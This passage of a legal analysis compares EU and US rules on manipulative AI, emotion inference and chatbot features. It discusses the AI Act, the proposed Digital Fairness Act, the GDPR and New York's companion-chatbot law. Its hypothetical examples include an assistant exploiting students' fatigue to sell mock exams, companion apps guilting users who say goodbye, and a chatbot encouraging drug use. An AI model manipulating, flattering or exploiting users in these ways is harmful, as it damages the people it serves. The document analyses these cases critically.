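The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission takes it to mean a significant adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or their financial interests. It considers how severe the harm is, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is well over the threshold. The chatbot therapist that learned to encourage drug use in simulated users would presumably be over it too, if a company released it to real ones.

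Selling people things they don't need is much less likely to count as significant harm. Suppose the opportunistic assistant persuades a million tired students to spend €10 each on mock exams they will never open, earning the company €10 million. The Commission regards the number of victims as relevant, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, the company has not caused significant harm, because no student lost more than €10.

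Companion apps that respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty about leaving are a closer case. Each appeal takes a minute or two of the user's time. The Commission gives less weight to short and reversible effects unless they are frequent, but it recognises that emotional dependence on a companion app can lead to serious psychological harm. A single appeal therefore falls short of the threshold, but a year of daily appeals might reach it if they made users dependent.

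A harm threshold is understandable in a law with such large fines, since without one the ban could cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. The Commission argues for reading Article 5 narrowly because the penalties are so severe. But the threshold means that Article 5(1)(a) protects people from process harm only when significant outcome harm is also likely.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

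The European Commission reads the ban on exploiting a person's social or economic situation as covering mostly lasting conditions, such as extreme poverty, though it accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may qualify. It excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely. By the same reasoning, exhaustion after three hours of physics wouldn't qualify either. If a company targeted an adult for being tired, that person would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

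A fifteen-year-old has a better claim than an adult, because the law lists being a child as a vulnerability and the Commission accepts that harm too slight to count for most adults may be significant for a child. One of its examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and creates unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The game exploits children's weak self-control, a weakness of metacognition, but the law protects them because of their age, so it would not give the same protection to an adult whose self-control was temporarily just as weak.

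### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a system causes no harm and isn't used to influence anyone, so it is the clearest case of a law that treats an inference as wrong by itself. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that the scientific basis for such systems is doubtful and that employees and students are in a weak position to object.

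The ban mentions only emotions. Elsewhere, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and the European Commission applies this definition to the ban for consistency. Under this reading, the ban also covers intentions, but applies only to inferences from biometric data. A court could disagree on either point.

Biometric data in the AI Act include behavioural characteristics such as voice, gaze and the way someone types, but not the content of what someone writes. The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

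If a school required its students to use the study assistant, the Commission's reading would have these results:

| What the assistant infers | From voice or typing rhythm | From the words typed |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety or frustration | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Interest or attention | Forbidden | Not covered |
| What the student intends | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Confidence in an answer | Unclear, but probably forbidden | Not covered |
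| Fatigue | Not covered | Not covered |

Confidence is the hardest of these states to classify. The company could argue that being unsure of an answer is a judgement about one's own knowledge, not an emotion, and the preamble doesn't include it among examples such as happiness, shame and amusement. But the list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission wants "emotions" read broadly. It treats inferring students' interest and attention as forbidden, though neither is a typical emotion. Confusion is easier to bring under the ban, since D'Mello and Graesser tentatively call it an emotion. In European schools, a cautious company would avoid estimating a student's confidence from a rising pitch.

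A system may still detect plain facts about someone's voice or face. The Commission does not count detecting a smile as emotion recognition, but it does count concluding that the person is happy. The software built by Keelawat and colleagues, which alerts a teacher to hesitation in students' speech, would be a borderline case. Counting "ums" and pauses is probably acceptable, but labelling the student "uncertain" because of them may not be.

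Because the ban covers only biometric data, the school's assistant may use a student's typed admission of doubt but not the rhythm of the keystrokes, even though the rhythm reveals far less. A company could comply by turning off the microphone and having a language model analyse the text instead. The doubts about the science also apply to text, since the models Jin and colleagues tested were poor at guessing what users thought. But a ban on inferring intentions from words would make tutoring software impossible.

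This ban does not protect a student who chooses to use the assistant at home, outside any school, even if it infers emotions from their voice. Such an assistant would instead be a "high-risk" system. The company would have to tell the student that it infers emotions and, from December 2027, meet requirements such as those for risk management and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed those requirements by sixteen months.

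Under the ban, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, but it may use it to track whether customers are. It may also use emotion recognition to train staff, as long as the results don't reach the people who decide on promotions and don't otherwise affect the working relationship.

The law forbids monitoring workers' general stress but not their fatigue. Software that analyses a flat, slow voice probably cannot always distinguish the two, so an employer could label its product a fatigue detector and learn much the same thing. The exclusion makes sense for lorry drivers, whose tiredness endangers other people, but less for call-centre workers, whose tiredness mostly affects their employer's targets.

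### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a consumer law, goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because it does not require significant harm. It forbids misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. The opportunistic assistant could break this rule by selling €10 mock exams. The average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant", which may not describe a student working at midnight, but the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

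On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Its Article 10 would ban online interfaces that companies design, organise or operate "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that other consumer and data protection law covers. Article 10 would apply to any seller with an online interface.

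Choosing when an app makes an offer is plausibly part of operating an interface. A chatbot's persuasive sentence is a less clear case, because "interface" may refer mainly to buttons and menus. The proposal's general ban on unfair practices might cover the sentence anyway.

A blacklist of ten dark patterns would accompany Article 10, and the Commission could extend it without new legislation. The list includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A companion app that kept pleading with people to stay after they said goodbye could therefore break the rules even if it never charged them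 for the extra conversation.

Article 12 would bar sellers from targeting advertisements by *profiling*, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, if they knew "with reasonable certainty" that the person was a minor. It would also bar them from using especially sensitive data for this purpose, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. In its impact assessment of the options for the proposal, the Commission had preferred a wider ban that also covered personalised advertising exploiting consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 does not include that ban. Advertisements aimed at lonely or exhausted adults would therefore be outside Article 12 unless the company used sensitive data to find those people.

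Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. This condition favours sellers with inaccurate detectors. In the invented example of tired students, the students were actually tired in only 44% of the flagged moments. Even if fatigue counted as a vulnerability, a seller could claim it never knew with reasonable certainty who was tired, and still earn more from each offer it made.

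Neither article obliges companies to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This is a sensible protection against surveillance, because a duty to know which customers were lonely would require companies to infer loneliness. But it doesn't explain why a company that has already made the inference should be free to use it for advertising. A rule against using estimates of vulnerability to sell things, however uncertain the estimates, would prevent this without requiring more surveillance.

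The Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities handle such cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's enforcement role is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

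Consumer groups broadly support the plan. In its statement *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, welcomes the plan for introducing clearer guardrails. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that retailers' associations want better enforcement and no new burdens on businesses that already comply.

The current directive defines vulnerable consumers by infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this for recognising that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that under the proposal being vulnerable is "no longer enough". She argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money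 worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

The wording supports both readings. Someone whose partner has just died would have a stronger case than under the old definition. But a tired student would struggle to show a circumstance "of such gravity", even though the seller may have been waiting for a customer to get tired.

The criticism of the proposal's Article 17 is more convincing. The article treats autoplay, streaks and some AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to offer an off switch, which helps only people who notice that they need it. The Commission considered having these features off by default and rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet in its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. Ströbele Romero (2026), in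 *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text, and neither has taken a position. The rules would apply twelve months after the law enters into force.

### Data protection law and inferred data

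The GDPR covers inferences about an identifiable person as well as the recordings behind them. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script are the candidate's personal data. An assistant's note that a student "lacks confidence in mechanics" is much the same. The student can ask to see it, and the company needs a legal basis for making it. The student can also object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop.

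Extra protection applies only to special categories of data. An inference that a student is depressed is health data, but an inference that the student is unsure or tired usually isn't. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if it can identify someone uniquely, but the AI Act doesn't require this. Typing rhythm that a school's assistant analyses for signs of frustration can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

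### Consumer protection and chatbot law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The closest law is a ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and most states copy in some form. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The million students who each lost €10 would therefore have a better argument under American consumer law than under the EU's AI Act. They could also argue that nobody can reasonably avoid a sales tactic that depends on a hidden estimate of their fatigue.

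Courts have not yet decided how far these general rules apply to chatbots' behaviour. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

New York's bill S9051B is more specific. It bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" to minors or to users whose age the company has not checked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

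The features include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user, flattery, emotional appeals and unprompted emotional content, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. These rules restrict what a chatbot writes to a young user. They would stop the study assistant from flattering a seventeen-year-old, even if the flattery was an accidental result of training. They might also stop it from kindly remarking that the student sounds discouraged, while still allowing it to detect the discouragement and choose an easier question without telling the student.

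Despite its name, the law covers more than companion chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Chatbots offered solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance" are exempt, but only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a physics tutor that also chats about exam nerves would not qualify.

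Business groups consider this far too broad. The Business Council of New York State argued in May that the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That seems exaggerated, because a company can keep its chatbot and remove the restricted features. But removing every emotional remark from a general-purpose chatbot is harder than removing a button, and a company may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers.

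### American laws on neural data

State laws that protect neural data mostly exclude what a microphone or keyboard can reveal. California's law covers information from measuring nervous system activity if it is "not inferred from nonneural information". Montana's excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and movement. The survey assistant built by Liu and colleagues measured skin conductance, which is a borderline case because nerves control the sweat glands.

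California's general privacy law does more for ordinary users. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, "psychological trends", attitudes or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see such inferences even when the company generated them internally. If the company is large enough for the law to apply, a student in California could therefore demand to see an estimate of their confidence that had become part of a profile, though this right wouldn't stop the company from making the estimate.

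The table compares how these rules treat some of the main practices:

| Practice | EU law in force | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school's assistant infers emotions from voice or typing rhythm | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Untouched | Untouched by neural-data laws |
| The same assistant infers them from typed words | Conditional: data protection rules apply | Untouched | Untouched by neural-data laws |
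| A seller times offers for tired adults | Conditional: the AI Act requires significant harm, consumer law a likely effect on decisions | Conditional: forbidden if it manipulates | Conditional: forbidden if unfair or deceptive |
| A seller targets advertisements at known minors by profiling | Forbidden on online platforms | Forbidden for other sellers too | Depends on the state |
| A chatbot flatters a minor | Conditional: forbidden if manipulative and significantly harmful | Conditional: forbidden if it manipulates | Forbidden in New York from January 2027 |
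| A chatbot flatters an adult | Conditional: same test, with less allowance for vulnerability | Conditional: forbidden if it manipulates | Largely untouched |
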